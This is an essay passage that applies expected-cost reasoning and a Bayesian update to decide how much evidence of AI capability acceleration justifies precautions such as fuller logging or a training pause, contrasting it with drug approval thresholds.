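If a missed alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, the precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent. $C_{\text{miss}}$ should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. A precaution that prevented half as much harm would be worthwhile only at probabilities above 18 percent.

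By the same reasoning, regulators should be much more certain before they approve a drug. If approving a useless or toxic drug does three times as much harm as withholding a good one, they should be more than 75 percent sure that the drug works. They should not approve it if the marker leaves the chance of benefit at 40 percent, even though a benchmark that implied the same chance of acceleration would easily justify the precaution.

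Even a poor proxy can be enough. Say the chance of real acceleration is 5 percent before anyone looks at the scores, and a jump in scores is three times as likely if the acceleration is real. After a jump, the probability is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 3}{0.05 \times 3 + 0.95} = 0.14$$

That is above 10 percent, so the government should act, although about six in seven such alarms would be false.

Critics of precaution can reply that people stop listening after six false alarms, so each one does more harm than wasting a measure. If lost credibility triples the harm of a false alarm, the probability needed to justify acting rises from 10 to 25 percent, and this jump in scores no longer meets it. Companies may also respond to a false alarm by loosening the threshold that produced it, as Mowshowitz expects. This is a good objection to dramatic measures based on thin evidence. It is a weaker objection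 to quiet measures, because few people will notice or resent a false alarm that led only to better record-keeping.

Governments and companies can therefore require a different probability of acceleration for each measure. If the burden of keeping fuller logs is a hundredth of the harm they could prevent, a 1 percent chance of acceleration is enough to justify them. A long pause in training whose burden equaled the harm it prevented would need a chance above 50 percent. Anthropic's August report described its threshold as a potential early warning, not as evidence that the threat had arrived, and most of the measures it plans once the threshold is reached are closer to logging than to a pause. An unconfirmed forecast can justify those measures, but an investor asked to pay for the same acceleration has good reason to wait for the confirmatory study.
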